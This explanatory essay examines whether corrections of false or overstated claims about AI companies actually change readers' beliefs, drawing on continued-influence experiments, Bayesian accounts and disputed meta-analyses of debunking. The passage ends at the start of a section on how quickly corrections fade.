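# Do corrections stick when AI risk communicators get facts wrong about AI companies?

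## What counts as an error about an AI company, and as a correction that sticks

A correction is any message that an earlier claim was wrong. Psychologists have studied for decades how corrections affect belief, mostly using stories about warehouse fires, robberies, politicians and vaccines. The same question arises for the false or overstated claims that people who warn about artificial intelligence sometimes make about the companies building it, among them Google and its research arm Google DeepMind, OpenAI (the maker of ChatGPT) and Anthropic (the maker of Claude).

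An AI risk communicator is any person or group that publicly warns about harms from AI. Most are campaign groups, researchers, authors or journalists, but some work in the industry and warn about their employer or its competitors.

Misinformation is information presented as true that turns out to be false, whatever the speaker intended. In everyday use the word often implies lying, but Ecker, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2022) use it without that implication in their research review, *The Psychological Drivers of Misinformation Belief and its Resistance to Correction*. They reserve "disinformation" for falsehoods that people spread in order to harm or deceive. Lewandowsky, Cook and colleagues (2020) make the same distinction in *The Debunking Handbook 2020*, a practical guide by 22 researchers. The 150 academics polled for *A survey of expert views on misinformation* defined the term as false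 and misleading information but disagreed about how much intention matters. Leaving intention out makes sense for AI risk communicators, since an author who copies a wrong figure in good faith and a lobbyist who invents one can leave a reader with the same false belief. Ecker and colleagues say more research is needed on whether readers handle an error differently when they suspect bad faith.

A correction can be a retraction or a refutation. A retraction only withdraws the claim: "It is not true that the company cut its safety budget." A refutation also explains why the claim is wrong and, where possible, what is true instead: "The company did not cut its safety budget; the lower figure came from a table that left out one of its two offices." (Both examples are invented.) Either can come from the person who made the mistake, the company, or a third party.

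### Four kinds of error

The simplest kind of error is a wrong number. The journalist Karen Hao (2025) corrected a sentence in her book that compared the water use of a proposed Google data centre in Chile with the local population's. The comparison was off by a factor of 1,000. A number has a source and a unit, so anyone who finds the source can redo the calculation.

Another kind of error is misreading a company's policy. The security firm Malwarebytes corrected its article *Gmail can read your emails and attachments to power “smart features”* (2025) two days after publication, having wrongly believed that Google might be using Gmail content to train its AI models. The policy's text usually settles an error like this, although many policies are vague enough that a careful reader can get them wrong.

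Another possible error is to accuse a company of breaking a promise it may never have made. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, wrote in its newsletter that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had failed to share their models with Britain's AI Safety Institute before release, and that their commitments to do so had "fallen through". But the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the published statement from the relevant summit session, contains no explicit pledge by any company to give such access. This type of accusation combines a claim about what the company did with a claim about what it had promised, and the first can be true even if the second is false. It is also the hardest of the four types to correct completely, because a company may have made the pledge in private. Someone correcting it honestly may only be able to say that no published text contains the promise.

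The last kind is a headline that goes further than its source. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026) reported on the blog post *When AI builds itself*, in which Anthropic wrote that it would be good to have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development. Anyone can check this in a minute by comparing the two texts.

One error can lead to another. A reader who believed that headline could later accuse Anthropic of breaking its promise when the company kept training models, and would then need two corrections.

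Whether a claim is an error also depends on when it was made. The US National Academies' *Understanding and Addressing Misinformation About Science* (2025) defines misinformation about science by the weight of accepted evidence "at the time". Claims about companies should be judged the same way, because companies change their positions. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models' capabilities, but added that this did not mean halting training. The June headline is still wrong about the June blog post. But someone who wrote in October that Anthropic's chief executive wanted slower progress was reporting accurately, and a "correction" citing the June text would itself have been misinformation.

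### Judgements, which work differently

In July 2025 Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at Anthropic, called the lack of safety reporting from xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, "reckless" and a break from industry best practice, as Fortune (2025) reported. We can check whether xAI had published a safety report for its new model and whether its main competitors publish such reports. But people who agree on those facts can still disagree about whether "reckless" fits, because that depends on their views on how dangerous the model is, how much good a safety report does, and how much caution a company owes to everyone else.

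Amodei uses the same word, writing that to build AI "too fast is reckless". A campaigner could accept every fact that Amodei accepts about Anthropic's pace and still call Anthropic reckless, because they disagree about what counts as too fast, which no retraction could settle. A company that asks a critic to "correct" the word is asking the critic to change their opinion, and experiments on retracting false factual claims are poor evidence of how often that succeeds.

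Claims about motive fall in between. ControlAI, a group campaigning for an international ban on developing superintelligence, published *Anthropic did not call for a pause on AI* to correct the pause headlines. Readers can check the title's claim against the blog post, but the article also describes the post's vague wording as part of a "deliberate PR approach" for pleasing opposed audiences. Rob Enderle, an analyst quoted by SiliconANGLE, thought the post was aimed at investors. David Sacks, an informal adviser to President Trump, had earlier accused Anthropic of using fear to bring in rules that would hurt its competitors. People at Anthropic did have some intention, so an internal memo could in principle refute any of these claims. Without such evidence, none of the three can be refuted from the public record, and it is safer to treat them as judgements than as errors to be corrected.

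Judgements do depend on facts, though. If a critic called a company reckless *because* it broke a promise, and it turns out there was no promise, the critic has lost a reason for the judgement. It may still be justified on other grounds, but the critic ought to say what they are.

### Four tests of sticking

To say that a correction "worked" can mean any of four things, and they come apart in practice.

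1. *Reach*: the correction gets to the people who saw the error. Views by people who never met the original claim do not count.
2. *Belief*: those people, asked directly, accept that the claim was false.
3. *Reasoning*: they stop using the claim to explain or predict other things.
4. *Opinion*: their view of the company returns to where the true facts would put it.

The gap between belief and reasoning is the best documented. *Does truth matter to voters?* describes an experiment by Ullrich Ecker and co-workers in which people read a made-up news story about a liquor store robbery. In the story, the police first suspected Aboriginal Australians but later no longer did. Most participants could recall the correction when asked. But when asked why the shop owner had struggled to understand the attackers, some answered that the robbers were speaking an Aboriginal language, a detail that wasn't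 in the story. In what psychologists call the continued influence effect, people keep using a corrected claim in their reasoning even though they saw the correction and often remember it.

Opinions can also persist after people accept a correction. Lewandowsky and colleagues give the example of someone who hears that a restaurant gave a relative food poisoning, accepts that it did not, and still avoids the place. They also warn that changing a factual belief often leaves attitudes and behaviour unchanged. *The continued influence effect and situation models* describes experiments with a fictional news story in which a firm is suspected of dumping toxic chemicals and then cleared. Participants tended to keep agreeing that the firm should take responsibility. The evidence on individual people is more mixed. *Did he or didn’t he?* notes that retracted allegations still affected impressions of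 a person in some studies but not in others.

An invented example shows how a correction can both stick and fail to stick with the same reader. Suppose a campaigner posts that Larkfield AI deleted the records of failed safety tests before releasing a model. Ruth has always thought Larkfield fairly trustworthy, 6 out of 10, but after reading the post she lowers her rating to 3. Two days later the campaigner posts a correction saying that Larkfield moved the records to a new archive and that an outside auditor has them all. Ruth reads the correction and believes it. When asked whether Larkfield deleted the records, she says no.

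The following week, Larkfield's model gives a user dangerous medical advice. A friend asks Ruth how that could have happened, and she replies that the company probably buried the tests that would have caught it. Her answer relies on the claim she rejected. She is then asked to rate Larkfield again, before she has given the medical story any weight, and she gives it 4. Nothing she still believes about the records explains the two missing points, so she fails on opinion as well. A survey with only the direct question would have counted her as a complete success.

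After a correction, a reader's opinion should be what it would have been had the account been accurate from the start, which is not always what it was before the error. Larkfield's true record happened to be harmless, so Ruth's rating should have gone back to 6. Hao's corrected comparison still has the data centre potentially using slightly more water than the whole local population, so a reader may reasonably end up thinking worse of Google than before they opened the book. Opinion can also overshoot, if people feel so sorry for a wrongly accused company that they forgive it things it really did.

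### Control groups, effect sizes and meta-analysis

Ruth's case depends on knowing what she would have thought without the false claim. Nobody knows that about a real person, so researchers compare groups. They treat a control group the same way as the other participants except for the one thing under study. They assign people to groups at random so that the groups otherwise differ only by chance.

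Experiments on corrections need two control groups. *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?* describes the standard design, which uses a story such as a warehouse fire. Some participants read that carelessly stored flammable liquids caused the fire and later read that this was wrong. Others read the same cause but no correction, and a third group never reads about the liquids. Everyone then answers questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and the researchers look for answers that draw on the liquids. Participants who read the correction typically give fewer such answers than those who got no correction, but often still give more than those who never read the claim.

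Effect size measures how much two groups differ. The common version, *d*, is the difference between their averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. By convention, a *d* of about 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average person in the higher group scores above about 58% of the lower group when *d* is 0.2, and above about 79% when it is 0.8.

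Suppose, continuing the invented example, that researchers test the Larkfield story on three groups of 100 people, and that the standard deviation of their trust ratings is 2 points. People who never saw the claim rate the company 6.0 on average, people who saw it uncorrected 4.0, and people who saw both claim and correction 5.2. The correction's benefit is (5.2 − 4.0) ÷ 2, a *d* of 0.6. The remaining damage is (6.0 − 5.2) ÷ 2, a *d* of 0.4. "Corrections work" and "misinformation persists" can therefore both be fair descriptions of the same experiment, so readers need to know which control group a result refers to.

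A meta-analysis averages the effect sizes from many experiments, giving more weight to the more precise experiments, which are usually the larger ones. Because *d* has no units, results from a ten-point trust scale and from a count of answers mentioning flammable liquids can be averaged together. The average is less affected by chance than any single result, but it can hide big differences between topics, and it will be too high if experiments that found no effect stayed unpublished.

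Laboratory studies cannot measure how many people a correction would reach, because the experimenter shows it to everyone who is supposed to get it. For real corrections about AI companies, anyone can look up the original claim and when the correction appeared, but readers were not randomly assigned, and there is no comparison group that never heard the claim. Conclusions about how such a correction affected readers' beliefs are inferences rather than measurements when they come from experiments on fires and robberies.

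## Why a retracted claim keeps shaping what people infer

The standard experiment on continued influence uses a story about a warehouse fire, which the psychologists Wilkes and Leatherbarrow published in 1988. Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert, of the University of Michigan, adapted it for a 1994 article, and researchers still use their design. Two of their earlier conference papers give the wording of the messages and the scores for what appear to be the same experiments.

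### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert (1993), in *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory*, gave students a booklet of 13 short messages to read in order:

1. At 8:58 p.m. an alarm call comes from a wholesale stationery warehouse.
2. A serious fire in the storage hall is already out of control.
3. The night guard had smelled smoke and raised the alarm.
4. The fire captain suggests that a short circuit in a closet off the hall started the fire.
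5. Police Investigator Lucas has reports that the closet held cans of oil paint and pressurised gas cylinders.
6. Firefighters describe thick, oily smoke, sheets of flame and intense heat.
7. Several explosions endangered firefighters.
8. Two firefighters have gone to hospital after breathing toxic fumes.
9. Workers had put out a small fire on the premises six months before.
10. The owner, who has insurance, puts the damage at hundreds of thousands of dollars.
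11. A second message arrives from Lucas: the closet had actually been empty before the fire.
12. The storage hall held paper, envelopes, school supplies and photocopiers.
13. The fire is out, and it has gutted the hall.

Message 5 falsely states that the closet held paint and gas, and message 11 retracts this. The messages in between describe oily smoke, explosions and fumes, which burning paint and gas would explain. Once the closet turns out to have been empty, nothing else in the story explains them nearly as well.

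The students then wrote down what they remembered, spent ten minutes on an unrelated task and filled in a questionnaire. They answered ten questions about facts in the messages and ten that required inferences, such as what could have caused the explosions or why an insurer might refuse to pay. In two final questions, they reported whether they had noticed any correction. A coder who did not know which version each student had read counted the inferences that were consistent with carelessly stored paint and gas.

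Johnson and Seifert (1992), in *Memory and Discredited Information*, compared students who read the claim and a late retraction with a control group told from the start, in message 5, that the closet was empty. The first group gave an average of 3.5 answers consistent with the paint and gas, compared with 1.3 in the control group, even though every student in the first group recalled the correction. The control group scored above zero because some people guess paint or carelessness without any prompting, so a single answer mentioning paint doesn't show that the person was relying on the retracted claim.

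The 1993 paper also included students who read the claim without a retraction. They gave 3.88 such answers, against 3.40 from students who read both, a difference small enough to be chance. A similar retraction had more effect when Bush, Johnson and Seifert (1994) used the story in *The Implications of Corrections*. Students who never heard of the paint gave 0.70 answers that fitted it, students who heard of it uncorrected gave 4.05, and students who read a simple retraction gave 2.16. That retraction removed a little over half of the claim's influence. Each of these groups had only about 20 students, so the results could easily differ this much from one experiment to the next.

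### A hole in the story

Johnson and Seifert's explanation is that readers connect events to their causes as they read. A retraction removes a cause but leaves its effects unexplained. Someone who is then asked about the explosions uses the one detail that would explain them, even though they know it was retracted. Psychologists call the reader's understanding of what happened a mental model or situation model, and on this view people prefer a complete model that contains an error to an accurate but incomplete one.

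If this is right, the paint should matter much less when it explains nothing. So Johnson and Seifert wrote a version in which the closet was empty and the person who raised the alarm managed a shop across the street that sold oil paint and gas cylinders. When asked, 80% of these students remembered what the shop sold. But they gave an average of only 1.13 answers that fitted the paint-and-gas theme, which rules out the idea that people simply repeat what they have recently read.

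The gap explanation also implies that a new cause should replace the old one. In a further experiment with 81 students, some read the usual retraction and then learned that firefighters had found petrol-soaked rags and suspicious empty drums, suggesting arson.

| What the students read | Answers fitting paint and gas | Answers fitting arson |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, no retraction | 4.32 | 1.47 |
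| Paint and gas, then a bare retraction | 4.14 | 1.33 |
| Paint and gas, then a retraction and the arson evidence | 2.60 | 4.00 |
| Arson evidence only | 2.10 | 4.33 |

The retraction alone again had almost no effect. Adding the arson evidence brought the score most of the way down to that of students who had never heard of the paint. But students given this evidence had not forgotten the paint. Across both memory tests, they mentioned the paint or gas 3.25 times on average without adding that the claim was wrong, compared with 0.29 times for students who had never heard of it.

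Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler tested the same idea on a political story in *Displacing Misinformation About Events* (2015). They told participants about a fictional politician's unexplained resignation and hinted at a scandal. Giving another reason for the resignation worked better than denying the scandal, even when strong evidence backed the denial.

If the explanation carries over to AI companies, a wrong number should be easier to correct than an accusation of concealment. Hao's mistaken water comparison explained little else about Google, and Hao replaced it with a corrected one. But a claim that a company buried a failed safety test can seem to explain a later accident or a researcher's resignation, and a bare retraction offers no other explanation for those events. This is an inference from studies in which students read about warehouses and politicians, not a measurement of how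 people respond to corrections about AI companies.

Bush and colleagues proposed that a simple retraction leaves a different gap, because it doesn't explain why anyone made the claim. In ordinary conversation we assume that people say things because they are true and relevant, so a reader who sees a claim and then its denial may decide that the claim was partly true. The researchers therefore wrote retractions that explained the mistake. In one, a delivery of paint and gas had been due but a truckers' strike had stopped it. The strike doesn't account for the explosions, so it cannot fill the causal gap, yet students who read this version gave an average of 1.74 answers consistent with the paint claim, compared with 2.16 after the simple retraction.

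That difference is small, and the statistical test that favoured explanations pooled the simple retraction with a more emphatic one that did worse. A later paper, *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, found no extra benefit from telling readers that a false claim began as a lie or an honest mistake. The evidence is stronger for supplying a new cause than for explaining how the error arose.

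### Remembering the claim but not the correction

Before Johnson and Seifert, the usual theory was that a reader learns about the paint, infers that it caused the explosions, and stores that conclusion. When the claim about the paint is later retracted, the reader stops believing it but doesn't go back and revise everything they had concluded from it.

The 1992 experiment tested this by giving some students the retraction in message 6, immediately after the claim and before any mention of the thick, oily smoke, the explosions or the fumes. These students had almost no time to draw conclusions from the claim before it was retracted. They still gave an average of 4.0 answers consistent with the paint, no fewer than the 3.5 from students who read the retraction late. Conclusions drawn before a retraction may still contribute to the effect, but they cannot fully explain it, because people also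 draw new conclusions from a withdrawn claim.

According to the retrieval explanation, the claim and its correction both stay in memory and compete. A question about explosions brings the paint to mind automatically, but remembering that the paint was not there takes effort. Sometimes that effort fails, and people recall the claim without recalling that it was false.

The retrieval explanation is compatible with Johnson and Seifert's finding that nearly all their students recalled the correction. Those students recalled it when writing down the whole story or when a question asked about corrections, and someone can do that and still not think of it while answering a question about fumes. Swire-Thompson (2022) also supports the explanation, citing work in which people believed misinformation less when they remembered the correction. But an early finding that susceptibility depends on how well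 a person updates their working memory has failed to replicate, according to *Executive function and the continued influence of misinformation*.

The gap explanation places the problem during reading, when readers fail to revise their picture of events properly, while the retrieval explanation places it later, when they forget to consult their revision as they answer questions. *The continued influence effect and situation models* (2026) describes an experiment that used this difference. Its 435 participants read the story about a company suspected of dumping chemicals. One reporter made the accusation and another withdrew it, and the researchers presented each as either a journalist with a good record or a blogger with a bad one. Half the participants learned the reporter's record just before reading each statement. The others learned it only after reading the statement and answering questions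 about how they understood the situation. Everyone then did unrelated tasks for 45 minutes before rating claims about the company.

The reporters' records affected ratings only among participants who knew about them while reading, even though all participants had the same information about the reporters by the time they gave their ratings. If continued influence arose purely from what people retrieve when they answer, the records should have affected both groups. How much of the accusation remained in a participant's understanding right after the retraction also predicted how much they agreed with it later. This early understanding fully accounted for the effect of the accuser's record and partly accounted for the effect of the retractor's.

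This is good evidence that much of the effect arises during reading. It does not rule out memory lapses as an additional cause, and the researchers report some results that their preferred explanation cannot account for.

### Not believing the retraction

A simpler possibility is that some readers remember the retraction but don't believe it. Johnson and Seifert could not detect this with their questionnaire, because they asked whether students had noticed a correction, not whether they accepted it. If disbelief were the whole explanation, the effect should disappear among readers who accept the retraction, and O'Rear and Radvansky reported in 2020 that it did.

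Ecker and Antonio (2021) tested this idea further by varying who issued the retraction. Retractions from untrustworthy sources had no effect, but a substantial continued influence effect remained even when participants rated the retraction as highly credible. Disbelief in the retraction therefore explains part of the effect. It probably explains more of it for real companies, whose denials many people have reason to doubt, than for a fictional police investigator.

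### Could it be rational?

Researchers have usually treated continued influence as a mistake. Desai, Madsen and Pilditch (2020), in *The rational continued influence of misinformation*, dispute that. Their argument, which the same researchers had set out in *Source reliability and the continued influence effect of misinformation* (2019), runs roughly as follows:

1. Readers of a news story never see the closet for themselves. They have only what sources report, and any source can be wrong.
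2. A first report therefore makes a claim more probable without making it certain.
3. A retraction is also a report from a source that can be wrong. To call continued influence irrational is to assume that readers know the retraction to be true, which they usually don't.
4. Whoever issues the retraction knows about the first report, and may even have made it. The two reports are therefore not independent, and independent reports are stronger evidence.
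5. When reports conflict, readers learn something about the sources as well as about the event. They should trust at least one source less, and not simply cancel the first report.

The conclusion is that a reader who weighs everything correctly can still end up believing the claim more than before they heard it.

In an invented example, a campaigner says that a company called Pellworth AI hid the result of a failed safety test, then withdraws the accusation a week later without saying why. Pellworth is one of 1,000 similar companies, 200 of which have hidden a result. Each company has one campaigner watching it. Half the campaigners are careful and half are careless, whether or not the company they watch has hidden anything. When a company has hidden a result, either kind of campaigner has a 60% chance of accusing it. When it hasn't, careful campaigners wrongly accuse it 5% of the time and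 careless ones 15%. Campaigners withdraw 60% of their false accusations. They also withdraw 20% of their true ones, because a lawyer's letter or a frightened informant can force them to drop a true story.

| Stage | Companies in this position | Of these, hid a result | Probability that the company hid a result | Probability that the campaigner is careful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before any accusation | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 50% |
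| After the accusation | 200 | 120 | 60% | 40% |
| After the withdrawal | 72 | 24 | 33% | 33% |

Campaigners accuse 120 guilty companies (60% of 200) and 80 innocent ones (20 by careful campaigners and 60 by careless ones). They later withdraw the accusations against 24 of the guilty companies and 48 of the innocent ones. So a reader who knew all these figures, remembered the withdrawal and made no errors would still put the chance that Pellworth hid a result at one in three, well above the 20% they started with. The reader would also trust the campaigner less.

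Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same answer in fewer steps. It multiplies the odds that a claim is true by how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The starting odds are 1 to 4, or 0.25. An accusation is six times more likely if the company is guilty than if it is innocent (60% versus an average of 10%), which raises the odds to 1.5. A withdrawal is a third as likely if the accusation was true as if it was false (20% versus 60%), which lowers the odds to 0.5, a probability of one in three.

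For the probability to return to exactly 20%, the withdrawal would have to be a sixth as likely if the accusation was true as if it was false. If campaigners almost never withdrew true accusations, say 2% of the time, the probability would fall to about 5%, and the reader should trust Pellworth more than at the start. So a return to the starting point is only one of many reasonable outcomes. An innocent Pellworth is still harmed, because a reader can reason well and still judge it unfairly when the withdrawal provides so little evidence. A rational reader should revise their estimate much further if the correction pointed to the published test result, because such a correction would be very unlikely if the company had hidden that result.

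This argument seems right, but it is less convincing as a description of what people actually do. Madsen and colleagues gave 101 people four short news stories and asked how likely a reliable source and an unreliable one would be to make each report. They put the average answers into a Bayesian network, a diagram of linked probabilities that a computer can update. According to the network, participants should still have believed the claim more after a retraction than they did at the start. Their ratings of statements about the stories did show the usual continued influence, but when asked directly how probable the claim was, they gave figures below the starting level.

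That fits poorly with the rational explanation. If a leftover one-in-three suspicion leads someone to blame Pellworth for its next accident, they should also report that suspicion when asked for the probability. It is hard to see how one degree of belief could produce both answers, but a reader with a gap in their account of what happened might well give both. The starting level is also less certain than it sounds, because the researchers inferred it from other participants' answers instead of asking for it.

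Desai and colleagues found that participants looked roughly Bayesian on average, although hardly any individual was. Many accepted the assumptions that would make it rational for a retracted claim to keep influencing them, but very few could carry out the update those assumptions required.

Another difficulty is that the model can fit almost any result. In *The Role of Worldview Congruence in Misinformation Correction*, Sanna, Pilditch and Lagnado (2025) told 200 Americans that a prosecutor had accused a politician of taking a bribe and that a second prosecutor had then denied it. Belief in the bribe rose by about 8 points on a 100-point scale after the accusation and returned to its starting level after the denial, regardless of the politician's party. A Bayesian model built from each participant's own estimates predicted the final beliefs fairly well. So the same kind of model can fit continued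 influence in one study and its absence in another, depending on the estimates participants give. The bribery study also measured belief only through direct questions, where continued influence is least likely to appear.

Sanna and colleagues warn that people can reason consistently without being rational. Someone convinced that companies threaten every critic into silence would treat each retraction as further proof of guilt, and could do so without making any error in calculation. The model takes a reader's assumptions as given, so it cannot show that they are sensible.

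Even so, the warehouse arson experiment fits both the gap explanation and the rational one. A perfect reasoner would also think less about paint after learning of petrol-soaked rags, because one good explanation for a fire makes another less necessary. The mismatch between what people say when asked directly and what they later infer is better evidence that something other than careful weighing is involved.

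### Backfire and illusory truth

A backfire effect occurs when people believe a claim more after a correction than they would have without one. Continued influence means only that some of the claim's effect remains after the correction. In Bush and colleagues' study, the more emphatic retraction stated that nobody had ever stored paint or gas anywhere on the premises. Students who read it gave an average of 3.16 answers consistent with paint being there, compared with 2.16 after the simple retraction. That difference could be due to chance, or perhaps the insistence made students suspicious. But students who read no correction gave 4.05 such answers, so the emphatic retraction still reduced the claim's influence rather than backfiring. *Vaccination against misinformation* notes that some researchers have reported backfire effects and others have failed to find them.

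The illusory truth effect comes from repetition and does not involve a correction. A repeated statement becomes easier to process, and people take that ease as a sign that it is accurate. Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, note that even knowing the subject well does not reliably protect people. Someone who has scrolled past "Pellworth hid a failed test" five times may find it more believable the sixth time, even if they have read nothing else about the company. Continued influence, by contrast, can follow a single reading and can affect someone who says, when asked, that the claim is false.

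The two effects can also add up. Some experiments have found that a retracted claim keeps more influence when people were more familiar with it. A reader who sees the accusation against Pellworth repeatedly but the withdrawal only once may keep suspecting the company, both because the accusation feels familiar and because it still explains things the withdrawal does not.

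## How far corrections move beliefs, and for how long

The warehouse experiments were too small, and their results too varied, to show how far a typical correction moves belief. Researchers have pooled many experiments in meta-analyses, but the average effects they report range from very large to nearly zero. Much of this variation arises because the meta-analyses compared different groups and included different experiments.

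### Benefit and remaining damage

Man-pui Sally Chan and colleagues pooled results from 6,878 participants in *Debunking* (2017). The data came from 20 experiments in eight reports, according to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The team gave a range for each of three effects:

| Groups compared | What the difference measures | *d* |
|---|---|---|
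| Saw the claim / never saw it | Original damage | 2.41 to 3.08 |
| Saw only the claim / saw claim and correction | Benefit of correcting | 1.14 to 1.33 |
| Saw claim and correction / never saw the claim | Remaining damage | 0.75 to 1.06 |

The middle row is evidence that corrections work, and the bottom row, from the same body of experiments, is evidence that misinformation persists. In a single experiment with all three groups, the benefit of the correction and the remaining damage would add up to the original damage. The pooled figures add up to less, presumably because not every experiment had all three groups, so dividing one by another would not reliably give the share of a false belief that a correction removes.

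Corrections worked less well when participants had come up with their own reasons for believing the claim. Someone who has spent a month arguing online that a company broke its word has probably come up with many such reasons.

Walter and Murphy's 2018 meta-analysis found that corrections had a medium-sized benefit, a correlation of .35, according to a passage that Chan and Albarracín (2025) quote in a reply to critics. A correlation (*r*) runs from −1 to 1, and with two groups of equal size, .35 equals a *d* of about 0.75.

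*A Meta-Analytic Examination of the Continued Influence of Misinformation* (Walter and Tukachinsky, 2020) combined 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that the influence misinformation kept after correction averaged only .05 as a correlation, or a *d* of about 0.1. If corrections removed all of that influence, chance alone would produce an average at least this far from zero about 4.5% of the time, so the evidence that any remained is fairly weak.

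Chan and colleagues' figure for remaining damage is at least seven times as large as Walter and Tukachinsky's, from about the same number of participants. Averages this far apart can't both describe the damage that remains after a typical correction. Walter and Tukachinsky's other results suggest how experiments could differ so much. Corrections worked less well when the false claim came from a credible source, when people had met it several times before it was corrected, and when the correction came late. They worked better when they were coherent and fitted the audience's worldview. An accusation against an AI company can easily meet all three unfavourable conditions, for instance if a respected researcher makes it, others repeat it for a week, and the correction comes after that.

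### The dispute over science misinformation

In 2023 Chan and Dolores Albarracín published a meta-analysis of attempts to correct false claims about scientific subjects such as vaccines and climate change. They wrote in the abstract that "attempts to debunk science-relevant misinformation were, on average, not successful". Several later papers took this to mean that correcting such claims is a waste of time.

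The average behind that sentence is an unusual one. Chan and Albarracín calculated the benefit of correcting and the remaining damage, put a minus sign in front of the damage, and combined the two into what they called the debunking effect. If one experiment measures both and they count equally, this comes to:

debunking effect = (benefit − remaining damage) ÷ 2

The debunking effect is zero when a correction repairs exactly half of the damage. In the invented Larkfield survey, the correction repaired 60% of the damage (a benefit of 0.6, with 0.4 remaining), but the debunking effect was only 0.1, which makes the correction look almost useless.

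In *Meaningless Means #4*, a post on the research-methods blog Data Colada, Simmons (2025) compared the calculation to a diet. If someone hoped to lose ten pounds and lost five, nobody would average the five pounds lost with the five not lost and conclude that the diet did nothing. Chan and Albarracín replied that they had used established multivariate methods, not a simple average. But Simmons found that the simple average of all their effects was 0.1138, close to the 0.1099 their method gave.

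Simmons and the two authors also calculated the parts separately from the same data:

| Effect | Chan and Albarracín | Simmons |
|---|---|---|
| Benefit of correcting | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Remaining damage, with a minus sign | −0.34 | −0.39 |
| Combined | 0.11 | 0.11 |

The columns differ slightly because of the statistical model. Simmons preferred one that accounts for results from the same study being related. The combined average is above zero largely because the data contain more measurements of benefit than of remaining damage. If psychologists had measured remaining damage more often, it would have been lower, even though corrections would have worked just as well.

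Butler, DeGutis and colleagues made the same objection in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation* (2025), published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, the journal that had published the meta-analysis. They blamed the null result on "inappropriate pooling of two distinct effect types". Chan and Albarracín's reply went online the same day, in October 2025, and appeared in the December issue.

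In their reply, the researchers give several reasons for pooling the two effects. Only 28% of the experiments measured both, so pooling gave the researchers far more data. Their main aim was also to find out what makes corrections more or less successful. Finally, they found signs that the two kinds of result were biased in opposite directions. Researchers who study corrections seemed to leave ineffective ones unpublished, while those who study persistence seemed to leave out cases where little persisted. These biases roughly cancel in the combined measure.

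That last argument is the best of them, but it only helps with the question of whether the benefit outweighs the remaining damage. Someone deciding whether to publish a correction wants to know whether it works better than staying silent. For that question, the bias means 0.39 is probably too high, but it doesn't eliminate the benefit. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of averages that fit the data, runs from 0.28 to 0.50.

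Two figures for the debunking effect are in circulation because Chan and Albarracín found mistakes in how they had coded some effect sizes, not because of the dispute over pooling. Their 2023 article reported *d* = 0.19, from 205 effect sizes. After they recalculated, the average was 0.11, from 245 effect sizes, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.26. The preprint of Butler and colleagues' article gives 0.19, and the journal version gives 0.11. For writers who use either figure, 0.11 is the better choice.

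The two sides disagree about how other researchers have read the paper. Butler and colleagues counted 18 of 52 citing papers (35%) that used it as evidence that corrections do little or nothing, whereas Chan and Albarracín counted six. In the table behind their recount, Chan and Albarracín did not confirm Butler and colleagues' reading of one citing paper, which called debunking messages "on average ineffective in stimulating belief change", because it was referring to the debunking effect. But the debunking effect doesn't measure belief change, so the citing paper did misread the result. Albarracín made a similar slip in a 2025 paper with Zhou, quoted in the reply, which describes the effect of the correction as not statistically significant.

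Butler and colleagues are right on the main point, and Chan and Albarracín now come close to agreeing, writing that they "never suggested that corrections had no effect" and calling the benefit small but significant. The null result for the combined measure is also fragile. In *Replication of Chan and Albarracín (2023)*, Hu, Lu and Yang (2025) reproduced it with the original data and code but found that the effect became significant under some other methods.

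Simmons also objects more broadly to the averages that meta-analyses report, including the favourable ones. The studies being averaged often test quite different things, and some are badly designed, so the average may not be meaningful. Simmons advises readers not to cite any of these numbers, including the 0.48, and to read the individual studies instead. The gap between the 2017 and 2020 meta-analyses supports this advice. It would be unwise to predict a precise effect, such as 0.39 or 1.2, for a particular correction about OpenAI.

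The direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Most of the individual correction effects in the 2023 data were positive. The American Psychological Association's consensus statement, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, likewise concludes that debunking generally reduces misperceptions without eliminating them.

The benefit for science (0.39) is also well below the one in the 2017 meta-analysis (1.14 to 1.33). Albarracín and Zhou point out that people often already hold beliefs about scientific subjects, whereas they have none about the imaginary warehouse in a made-up story. Corrections may therefore work better for claims about an obscure AI start-up than for claims about Google, which more people already have opinions about.

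### Backfire

Few researchers now regard backfire as a general danger of correcting. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* reports four experiments in which every type of correction substantially lowered belief in the false claim compared with no correction. It concludes that backfire caused by repeating a false claim, and so making it more familiar, "should not be considered a concern". Some corrections may still have backfired with some people, but a communicator who stays silent for fear of backfire is probably making the wrong choice.

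The science dispute could mistakenly revive the fear that corrections backfire, because Chan and Albarracín write that a negative debunking effect would signal backfire. Under their definition, a correction that repairs 40% of the damage also gets a negative score, even though it leaves people with more accurate beliefs than they would have had without it. A correction backfires only if people would have held more accurate beliefs without it.

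A better-supported side effect is that people become more doubtful in general. *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism* describes tests of fact-checking, media literacy and news coverage of misinformation in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. In the United States and Poland, almost all the interventions lowered belief in false claims, but they largely lowered belief in true ones too. None had a significant effect in Hong Kong. If the same happens with AI companies, correcting a false accusation against Anthropic could leave readers slightly less willing to believe an accurate one.

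### How quickly the benefit fades

Most laboratory experiments on corrections last under an hour, so they can't show whether a correction lasts. When researchers survey the same people again later, they usually find that much of the benefit has gone.

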